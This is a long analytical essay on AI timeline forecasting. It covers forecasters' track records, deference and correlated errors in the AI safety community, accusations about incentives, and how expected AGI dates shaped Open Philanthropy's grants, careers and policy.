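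A participant used these remarks to argue that Cotra's forecast hadn't clearly aged worse than Yudkowsky's. Her median for transformative AI was 2050, which the participant converted to about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The date attributed to Yudkowsky, late 2028, will prove closer than Cotra's only if such an AI arrives before 2042, the midpoint between the two, so the comparison may not be settled for years.

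Yudkowsky replied that people "can do better by saying 'I don't know'" than by saying a lot of wrong things. By his account, he had told Cotra that her premises were false and that nobody knew the date. He said he had called her timelines too long only because people insisted that he name a direction. His critics answered that he had argued against late dates far more often than against early ones. If the very early forecasts from Anthropic and others fail, they said, Cotra will deserve some credit for resisting them.

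Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's dates were too late has held up well. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low, and she has since moved her dates earlier. But he risked little by naming only a direction. Forecasters are usually scored on the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, so she will score 0.72 if it does and 0.02 if it doesn't. Yudkowsky gave no probability to score, so he can't get a bad score, but he also can't claim to have beaten her by much.

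The bet will have a clearer outcome. If people are still here in 2030, Yudkowsky will have lost, and if he is right, no one will be alive to collect. Losing would not make his general warning about AI stronger or weaker.

### From test scores to AGI dates

On AI questions that have been settled, people in or near the safety community have mostly done better than outsiders. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, Cotra's forecast of spending and even Christiano's low odds on the Olympiad were closer to what happened than the superforecasters' answers. But there is little evidence that doing better on these questions makes their AGI dates more reliable.

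The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations that were all close to zero. The test covered only a few years and measured beliefs about risk, not AGI dates. Still, if accurate forecasters had all leaned the same way on AI's long-run dangers, the correlations should have shown it.

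Expecting fast progress on tests has also become less of an advantage. In a survey about 2025, forecasters predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI found that participants who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the rest, so they were likely to be further off when scores came in below the typical forecast.

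Some bolder predictions failed by a wide margin. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Kokotajlo told Collier that "sensible moderates" had repeatedly been wrong about AI over the past decade, but he also named Dario Amodei as one of the people who had expected AGI by now.

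Even perfect predictions of test scores wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive. Lifland and the founders of Mechanize could agree on every score for the next two years and still predict AGI dates decades apart, because they disagree about how close an AI that passes the tests is to doing the actual work.

The tournament's next questions close in 2030, and one is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, though only five experts answered. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

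## Did people reach their views independently?

Many people in AI safety now expect AGI around 2030. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they had each studied the question independently, but it would add little to the original forecasts if most of them had listened to the same few forecasters.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that most people were deferring to others. Asking people for their timelines had become fashionable, but few had worked out a view of their own, and people rarely explained where their dates came from. They might therefore be treating each other's dates as new information when all the dates came from about ten people. Clarke worried that this would make people too confident, and that groups who mostly talked to one another would settle on similar dates for no good reason.

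### Whom people trusted

At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Clarke asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, where deferring means adopting a belief because someone else holds it.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that the two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent view. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left these groups intact.

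Even the leading figures did not reach their views independently. Clarke put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions and arguments. Cotra's project had grown partly out of discussions with Christiano, and Karnofsky relied heavily on her method. Clarke put Kokotajlo in a separate cluster, but he had reached his 2030 median by changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet. Someone who trusted Cotra, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo was therefore relying on a single framework. Of the five people named most often, only Yudkowsky rejected that framework outright, and he declined to give a date.

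Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone whose decisions depended on timelines. Clarke didn't ask why respondents trusted the people they named or how much weight they gave those people's views. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a view their own.

That last problem probably made people look more independent than they were. A commenter pointed out that people find it embarrassing to admit, even to themselves on an anonymous form, that they have no view of their own. One respondent later wrote on LessWrong that they might have claimed an independent view when they had confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They thought Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them heavily, although they would have given both methods less weight if they were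 new to them. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to the leading ones.

### What agreement is worth

A standard formula in statistics shows how much information overlapping forecasts contain. It uses the correlation between forecasters' errors, which is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

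n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from setting the errors of two averages equal and solving for m. If each forecast has an average squared error of σ², the average of m independent forecasts has an average squared error of σ²/m, because their mistakes partly cancel. Shared mistakes don't cancel, so for the average of n correlated forecasts it is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 20 divided by 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones.

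| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasts that 20 are worth | Independent forecasts that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each forecaster is typically wrong by ten years, the average of 20 independent forecasts will typically be wrong by about two years. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by about seven years, and the 20 forecasts are worth only about 1.9 independent ones. Asking 20 more people of the same kind raises that to only 1.95, while asking one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.9, as long as that person's forecast gets enough weight.

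The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real correlation before AGI arrives, because nobody knows how wrong each forecast is. The range of dates people give doesn't reveal it either. At 0.5, the error everyone shares is typically as large as each person's individual error, but only the individual errors show up as disagreement. So a group whose dates typically fall ten years from its average could easily have an average that is ten years off.

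Forecasters can also make correlated errors without copying each other. Two forecasters who have never met will make similar mistakes if both extrapolate METR's time horizons and time horizons turn out to be a poor guide to AGI. This overlap certainly exists, since even Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil were looking at largely the same models and trends. Good evidence should influence everyone who sees it, but it is still only one piece of evidence when many people cite it.

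### How beliefs spread

In a comment on Clarke's 2022 post, Evan Gaensbauer described how one prediction spread in 2018. More than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said many smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those smart people, who said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hardly anyone could or would explain the reasoning. The prediction came true about a year later, but the agreement among the people who repeated it was little more evidence than Hassabis's opinion alone.

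Another commenter on the post described a rule for learning from someone else's opinion by multiplying one's own odds by theirs. If someone starts at 50% on whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and a friend says 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, the rule gives 60%. Three such friends raise it to 77%, and ten raise it to 98%. But if all ten got their opinion from the same person, the right answer is still 60%.

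Even careful people can copy a mistake. In a laboratory experiment by the economists Anderson and Holt, participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. If the first two balls suggested the wrong urn, the third person could reasonably follow the first two guesses and ignore their own ball, and so could everyone after them. When this happened, later balls that pointed to the right urn didn't change the guesses.

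People may also copy a belief while thinking they have checked it. Someone who hears a date along with technical reasons for it may believe the reasons persuaded them, when they really trusted the speaker. They also hear only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on. Clarke admitted making this mistake many times.

Professional forecasters of AGI timelines have described similar influences. Lifland told the AI Futures Project's readers that his mid-2024 change was partly due to the people he spent time with. His account is believable because it makes his forecast look less rigorous. But that change was only three years of a 28-year shift.

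Kokotajlo describes the influence of models on his views, rather than that of colleagues. He told Yudkowsky that working with Cotra's spreadsheet had shifted his intuitions in 2020. In 2025, his intuitions helped determine whether he found Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about gaps convincing. So when his model and his intuition agree, they shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

This is good evidence that copying happens, but it doesn't show that copying determines most forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together every day, and their median forecasts for AGI were still four years apart in April 2026. Copying probably has a larger effect on people who have never tried to make a forecast. Clarke concluded from the survey that someone could shift the community's beliefs more than Clarke had expected just by talking to a lot of people about timelines.

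### Who joins the field

A community can also agree because people who disagree don't join it. One commenter on Clarke's post compared this to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. About 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. Philosophers of religion know the arguments best, but people who already believe in God are more likely to choose the subject.

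An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people study AI timelines independently, and 100 of them conclude that AGI is near. If half of those 100 go into AI safety, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the field ends up with 50 people who expect AGI soon and 45 who don't. Most of the field then expects AGI soon, although only a tenth of those who studied the question do.

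People who expect AGI within ten years are almost certainly more likely to join the AI safety community, because the work looks much more urgent to them. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Lifland allowed for it in 2021 by discounting short timelines, but he later had to move his own dates earlier repeatedly.

The same problem affects some apparently independent checks. A participant in the thread under Yudkowsky's post argued that many users of Metaculus and Manifold are effective altruists or LessWrong readers who worry about AI, or people who work in it. If so, forecasts on Metaculus agree with those of the AI safety community partly because they come from many of the same people. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were further removed from the community, but they were also less accurate about AI, and an independent forecast improves an average only if it is reasonably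 accurate.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller added that people can be too quick to reject outsiders. If AI safety researchers dismiss the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, they might respond to his doubts about deep learning by expecting AGI even sooner. Miller thought researchers might ignore whole fields relevant to timelines in the same way, such as evolutionary psychology and the history of technology.

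### The case that incentives favour early dates

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the best-known accusation of this kind in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She began with an unnamed AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret so that nobody could use them to build AGI sooner. Her colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

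Taylor argued that people who predict quick success find it easier to raise money. The leader of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received 1.3 billion euros in European Union funding, though many people considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of rivals can also help researchers raise money. When Japan began an ambitious AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to get more government funding, according to colleagues quoted in the *New York Times*.

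She also thought the field punished doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI research in 1965, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. When Marcus criticized deep learning in 2018, some researchers objected that he offered no alternative. Taylor pointed out that a criticism can be correct even if the critic has nothing better to propose. She thought most people were deceiving themselves rather than lying deliberately.

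One commenter on LessWrong replied that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, so the incentives of technology companies didn't explain their views. Another answered that nonprofits and universities also gain when people think a new technology is dangerous and want expert guidance. The first commenter also thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. A third agreed that AI researchers faced pressure towards late dates, saying many of them feared that hype would end in another collapse of funding and considered late dates more scientific. Taylor accepted that pressure to hold mainstream opinions could favour later dates, but thought the pressure towards early ones was having large effects.

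Her historical cases show that people trying to raise money have exaggerated what computers would soon do, but the essay contains no example of anyone in AI safety changing a forecast for that reason. Events since 2019 have also fit the views of the people she distrusted better than hers. Six years after the essay, one commenter wrote that AI's promoters, whatever their motives, had been right that people were underestimating it. These events make the word "scam" harder to defend, though they don't show that the promoters' reasoning was good, and the 20 years haven't passed.

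### Secrecy in 2018

Taylor was right that people kept arguments about early dates private. She reported that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, in case this brought AGI closer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled attending a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that people who heard their views would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

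The participant didn't name the speakers or say what dates they had in mind, and recalled the event seven years later. But the account fits MIRI's decision to keep some research private, and William MacAskill's memory that some advisers close to Open Philanthropy expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. The participant thought this secrecy had done a lot to shape what Open Philanthropy appeared to believe.

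Secrecy may have been reasonable. One of Taylor's commenters compared it to physicists keeping quiet about whether an atomic bomb was possible. But people can't check a secret argument, so they can only trust the speaker or ignore them. Secrecy also distorts the public record, because someone counting published forecasts in 2018 would have missed some of the earliest predicted dates.

The talk only partly fits Taylor's theory. People who exaggerate to attract public attention don't usually ask their audience to keep quiet. A secret argument could still help persuade donors in private, as Taylor suspected, but nothing in the participant's account suggests that the speakers were raising money.

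### The case that funders favoured late dates

Yudkowsky makes nearly the opposite accusation. He accepts that people at Open Philanthropy were earnestly trying to find the truth, but he thinks they didn't realise how hard it is to form beliefs that aren't influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". He also thinks researchers knew what the funder believed and adjusted what they told it, sometimes without noticing.

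He pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its views on AI. He said all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk, as he would have predicted. Another participant had the impression that Open Philanthropy wasn't excited about the winning entries and had taken on the contest only because the FTX Future Fund, which started it, had collapsed.

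Yudkowsky also suspected that the superforecasters had told the funder, Open Philanthropy, what it wanted to hear. The same participant replied that the superforecasters had expected much slower AI progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff did. If they had been trying to agree with the funder, they would have forecast faster progress. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might have signalled that it wanted disagreement, as long as the dates were later than its own. But someone could just as easily argue that such an organisation would want more extreme forecasts, to make its own look moderate. An explanation that fits both agreement and disagreement is very hard to test. Yudkowsky then conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters had been honest and wrong.

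Jacob Steinhardt's experience supports the simpler explanation. He said in the thread that Open Philanthropy had paid for the 2021 forecasts he commissioned, which badly underestimated progress on MATH. But as a check, he had also consulted some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and the results surprised them too.

Other testimony suggests that Open Philanthropy tried not to influence the views of the people it funded. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI once asked an Open Philanthropy employee for their view on a question, and the employee refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's views. The researcher found this frustrating, and accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy mainly because they considered its staff good thinkers, and much less because of its money.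 He thought LessWrong readers deferred to Yudkowsky for the same reason, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

The history of Tom Davidson's report is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT came out, when early dates had become more respectable. But someone who worked on the report's model said that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, that Davidson had spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. So an Open Philanthropy researcher was working out an argument for earlier dates well before they became respectable. Such reports usually went through a long expert review before publication, though a cynic could read the delay as a sign that the funder had been waiting for opinion to shift.

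Nobody in the thread identified a forecaster who had changed a date to please a funder. This is weak evidence that no one did, because people admit more readily to being influenced by friends than by money, and may not notice either influence. Both accusations about incentives are still suspicions. Together, they are also a weaker explanation for agreement, because opposing pressures would tend to push people's dates apart.

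### Did people trust Yudkowsky too much?

Yudkowsky has had a major influence on other people's beliefs. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) accepted that it is reasonable for anyone who hasn't studied AI much to defer to respected people, but warned against giving Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight. He wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky announced in 2022 that he expected AI to kill everyone.

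Garfinkel based his case on Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and that his own team would be able to build AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI progress would come in a sudden jump, inside a single project, without much computing power. Garfinkel thought these examples showed that Yudkowsky tended to hold dramatic views too confidently, though he still took Yudkowsky's arguments about AI risk seriously.

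One commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but suggested correcting for this and still giving a lot of weight to a more cautious version of his worldview. If Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, a claim he considers 90% likely deserves 45%. Errors that large would give him a terrible forecasting score, but 45% is still high for an idea that most people have never considered. Another commenter answered that this shows only that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, and that people can learn from his ideas without giving his probabilities more weight than other researchers'.

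In reflections added under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. The post's examples justify caution about Yudkowsky's confidence, but they can't show how much people were deferring to him.

In Clarke's survey, taken four months later, respondents named Yudkowsky much less often than Cotra, so he wasn't the main authority on dates, at least in this group. But Garfinkel was writing about the risk of catastrophe, where Yudkowsky may have had more influence. One commenter on Clarke's earlier post recalled that in 2014 and 2015 the argument for dangerous AI seemed sensible, but that they believed it mostly because Yudkowsky was so much smarter.

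### Keeping forecasts separate

In Toby Ord's 2017 exercise at Oxford, the participants drew their curves without seeing one another's, so they couldn't adjust their answers on the spot.

Someone replying to the account of the 2018 talk suggested that people with secret forecasts should publish a hash, a short code computed from a text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but it lets the writer prove later what they wrote. Hashes would have settled several arguments about who believed what before ChatGPT, but they wouldn't have helped anyone check the reasoning at the time. One of Taylor's commenters proposed that forecasters publish their full probability distribution and say how much of it depends on arguments they can't share.

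Forecasters can also report what they would believe if they ignored other people's opinions. In a note on the page for *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster says they gave probabilities close to this independent view "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account makes their distribution a little wider and its median later. But they add that the two views are hard to separate, because even the independent one came from talking to many different people.

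## Did timelines change what the field funded and did?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky said he believed that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had expected AGI in 30 years or more and had put the chance of AI ruining the world at 10% or less. He also thought these beliefs had controlled its funding and that it had promoted them at the expense of better ones, and he asked people to prove him wrong. His examples were Cotra's 2020 report and one by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of getting a grant.

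He said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT came out, people who expected AGI sooner and put the risk higher had decided where substantial amounts of money went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. It wouldn't count that the organisation had let its staff disagree, or that it had publicly conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

### What people close to the funder said

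Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, partly confirmed the dates. In November 2021, and for several years before that, he had given transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. His median was ten years later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AGI later. (He now gives it more than 50% by about 2031.)

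But Karnofsky denied that his median had determined his decisions. He said he had spent a lot of time working out what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but doesn't need an exact forecast of its price.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied to Yudkowsky that many Open Philanthropy staff had median AGI timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%. He said many also thought they could do more good in worlds where AGI came early and was dangerous, so they concentrated on those. He had the impression that most AI safety funding targeted such worlds. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI accepted Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs, but thought that, for the same reason, those beliefs had made little difference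 to its grants for technical research.

If Shlegeris is right, a 30-year median did not determine funding decisions. But his reply doesn't quite meet Yudkowsky's test, because he named nobody who both expected AGI early and had decided on a large grant. He was also describing an organisation he didn't work for.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, is the closest thing to a named example, but the view he posted in *lukeprog's quick takes* was about risk, not dates. He wrote that since 2010 he had believed, based on his own reasoning, that if anyone built superintelligence under roughly present conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all power. He added that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view.

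The evidence of public promotion is weaker. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Yudkowsky thought this was unhelpful in a situation he saw as headed for disaster. Another participant cited a 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry, which the Future of Humanity Institute had helped to write. It quoted a survey median of 2040 for human-level AI, which was 23 years away rather than 30. But this was one passage in a report from Oxford, which also warned that such surveys are unreliable.

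The argument then moved from who controlled the money to whether the money had been useful. Yudkowsky argued that even a funder preparing for AGI to arrive early could do harm. If a funder told researchers that AI was probably far off and wouldn't kill everyone, but offered to pay for some papers just in case, he expected those papers to make things worse on balance. Shlegeris asked whether this meant that his own evidence, even if true, wouldn't change Yudkowsky's mind.

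Karnofsky thought the people who expected AGI soonest had often given bad advice about funding. Many wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and less for policy, and some wanted Open Philanthropy to spend as fast as it could. Even assuming AGI was now a year away, he didn't wish Open Philanthropy had followed this advice. Similarly, a commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, pointed out that a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 would have funded its plan to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team.

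Some people also rejected the premise that the old dates were bad. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky posted the same challenge, titotal objected that nobody can know whether they were bad before AGI arrives. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI capable of making the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. He still considers 2050 a reasonable median for that, and his own median is about 2045.

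### What the public record shows

The grants themselves are public. *Timeline of AI safety* lists these among the largest or most relevant ones before ChatGPT.

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington | $55 million over five years |

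Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was little more than a year old and openly wanted to build AGI, is hard to explain if Open Philanthropy was planning only for the 2050s. But Open Philanthropy might also have wanted influence over a laboratory that would matter whenever AGI arrived. CSET's advice to governments could be useful whether AGI came early or late. The fellowship for doctoral students that Open Philanthropy ran from 2018 makes more sense if it expected AGI later, because the students would need years to become established researchers.

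Reputation also seems to have affected MIRI's funding. A participant in the LessWrong thread recalled Open Philanthropy saying that it could justify giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. The participant had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI's staff as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If reputation was the reason, a funder that expected AGI in ten years might have given MIRI the same small grant.

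In 2019, Open Philanthropy began using a separate committee to set the size of some grants, including MIRI's. If its members expected AGI early, the committee would be a good answer to Yudkowsky's first test, but nobody in the thread mentioned it.

Nine days before ChatGPT came out, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) announced the essay contest that Yudkowsky criticised. In September 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported that six of the 135 entries shared $225,000.

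Judging by their titles, four of the winning essays, which got $162,500 of the money, fit Yudkowsky's complaint that the winners all argued for later dates or lower risk. One argued that financial markets weren't expecting AGI within 30 years, and another that evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to suddenly outrun its good behaviour. A third put the chance of AI secretly deceiving its developers below 1% by default, and a fourth argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. The other two winning essays were about statistical methods for estimating the risk.

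But Schukraft explained that the judges didn't endorse everything in these essays, and sometimes liked one because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Open Philanthropy also gave a $75,000 prize for the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters had expected slow progress. It called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", which suggests that it didn't expect late dates itself. However, the prizes came ten months after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence about the period Yudkowsky asked about. Together, they were also worth only 1% of the OpenAI grant.

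The same announcement weakens his suspicion that the superforecasters had told their funder what it wanted to hear. Open Philanthropy said it had given no money specifically for the tournament, which ended in October 2022. Two months later it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research, so the organisers might still have hoped for its support.

The best evidence that people near Open Philanthropy acted on short AGI timelines may be their investments. According to one participant, some of its advisers earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than market prices implied. By contrast, three essayists shared a $50,000 prize for an argument based on the calm in those same markets.

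The public record can't show how much of the money was meant for scenarios in which AGI arrives early, because a grant's size doesn't reveal what date the grantmaker had in mind. Internal memos might show this if they compared a grant's value under different AGI dates. The public record also can't show who decided not to apply, or changed their proposals, because they thought Open Philanthropy expected AGI late.

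### How a 20% chance can outweigh the other 80%

Shlegeris's account depends on weighting each possible timeline by both its probability and how much present safety work would matter in it, which can make the median nearly irrelevant. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and safety work done now is worth five times as much if it does. The early case then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the expected value of the work, and the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come late should still care more about how the work would turn out if it comes early.

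The usual reason for a number like five is that if AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. If AGI comes in 2060, thousands of people may have worked on the problem by then, with better knowledge of what the dangerous systems look like.

If AGI has probability p of arriving early, the early case matters more in expectation when work is worth more than (1 − p)/p times as much in that case as in the late one. This threshold is 4 times at 20%, 9 times at 10%, and about 5.7 times at Cotra's 15% chance by 2036. Her report could therefore have justified spending mostly on early AGI or mostly on late AGI, depending on how much more work is worth if AGI comes early, which is even harder to estimate than the date.

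Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that the case for focusing on short timelines is weaker than it looks. If AGI arrives later, people have more time to gather resources and understand the problem. Timelines also affect how good the future will be if people avoid an AI takeover. A fast transition increases the risk that a small group seizes extreme power, while a slow one gives authoritarian governments such as China's more influence.

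The study's Effective Altruism Forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, estimates that the future is worth 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. If the other 80% in the example consists of medium timelines, that reverses the result. The factor of five falls to between 3.3 and 3.8, and the early case contributes only 0.67 to 0.77, less than 0.8. But the study also estimates that the future is worth 55% to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones, so the early case still comes out ahead if the other 80% consists of long timelines. These percentages rest on guesses about world politics, so the early case's narrow lead in the original example isn't persuasive.

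Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover probably matters most if AGI is two to ten years away. Direct work matters most towards the early end of that range and funding towards the late end, so a researcher and a donor with the same forecast might reasonably plan for different years.

Some work can't help at all if AGI comes early. The next example, also with invented numbers, compares a quick research project with building a new academic field over decades.

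| | Value if AGI comes within ten years | Value if it comes later | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| New academic field | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

At 20%, building the field is better, even though the quick project gets more than half of its value from the early case. The two are equally valuable at about 29%. Dates therefore matter most to people choosing between quick and slow work. A funder that can pay for both may not need to know the date very precisely.

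An early investor in Anthropic applied similar reasoning to his savings. His donations grow with his wealth, and he thought the world would need them more if AI progressed quickly, so he wanted to own something that would gain value in that case. A critic worried that the investment had helped another company start building AGI.

### Organisations and careers

When organisations changed direction, the expected date of AGI was usually only part of the reason they gave. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. Whether alignment research succeeds in time depends on how hard the problem is as well as on when AGI arrives. Someone who thought alignment would take a century could make the same decision with a median AGI forecast of 2060.

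MIRI's timelines also don't explain why it differed so much from Open Philanthropy. After Cotra's 2022 update, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared her median of 18 years away with a recent estimate of 14 years from someone at MIRI. The two sides disagreed much more about how likely AGI was to end in disaster. Yudkowsky attributes the change after 2022 to ChatGPT making people willing to listen, which would make public communication more worthwhile no matter when AGI was expected.

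Timelines more clearly changed the work of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. In 2025, it announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, partly because AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030. It had ranked AI among the world's most important problems for years, so the early date changed how much of its work went into AI more than it changed AI's ranking.

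The argument that individuals should respond to shorter timelines is older. *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* is a 2018 summary of the researcher Andrew Critch's advice. Its writer had expected in 2016 that AGI was 25 to 100 years away, but by 2018 thought ten years was plausible and thirty quite likely. The summary opens with this change as a reason for readers to think about AI risk themselves, then gives practical advice on what to learn and how to use money to free up time.

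A common form of the question is whether to do a doctorate. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in October 2026 will finish in autumn 2031. Kokotajlo's median forecast in April 2026 put AGI about two years before that, and Lifland's put it nearly two years after. The choice also depends on how soon a beginner can do useful work. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought people overestimated how long this takes and had seen a few beginners make useful contributions within a year, though they generally already knew machine learning. A student who can do good research without the degree may do better to start work immediately, even if they expect AGI to arrive late.

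People can also overreact to short timelines. *Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 post, describes people who abandon promising projects because they might not pay off fully until 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and usually find something worse. The writer suspects that many of them do less good even over the shorter period. A project that peaks in 2029 can still do some good in 2027, and continuing it doesn't require a new search.

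Expecting AGI to arrive late has also affected careers. One researcher moved into full-time safety work later than he otherwise would have, partly because he thought he had more time to prepare. He also recalled that academic colleagues had looked down on anyone who took AGI seriously, which made it harder for him to feel the implications of his own beliefs.

Decisions about having children are harder to trace, because people seldom publish their reasons. Yudkowsky's 2022 remark about children living to see kindergarten was aimed at prospective parents, but there is no evidence of how many changed their plans. The decision also depends on how people expect AGI to turn out, as well as when. Someone who thinks it will kill everyone might hesitate to have a child even if they don't expect it until 2045.

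### Policy

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that even "long" timelines had become short. People who called AGI distant had once meant many decades or centuries, but now they often meant ten or twenty years. That would give governments very little time to prepare. She therefore thought that anyone who ruled out human-level AI within 20 years had to justify that view.

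One reader replied that the burden of proof was still on people who predicted early dates, and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. But researchers can think AGI needs new approaches and still expect those approaches within 20 years. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 22 years after Toner was writing. That supports her description of informed opinion, though the survey's later date for full automation of labor doesn't.

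Another reader thought the date hardly mattered for policy. If AI replaced a fifth of the work in programming, customer service and similar fields, millions of people could lose their jobs long before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Governments would have to prepare for that whenever AGI was expected.

*AI 2027* brought the argument for early AGI dates to many people who would never have read a forecasting model. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, but that does not show that it changed policy.

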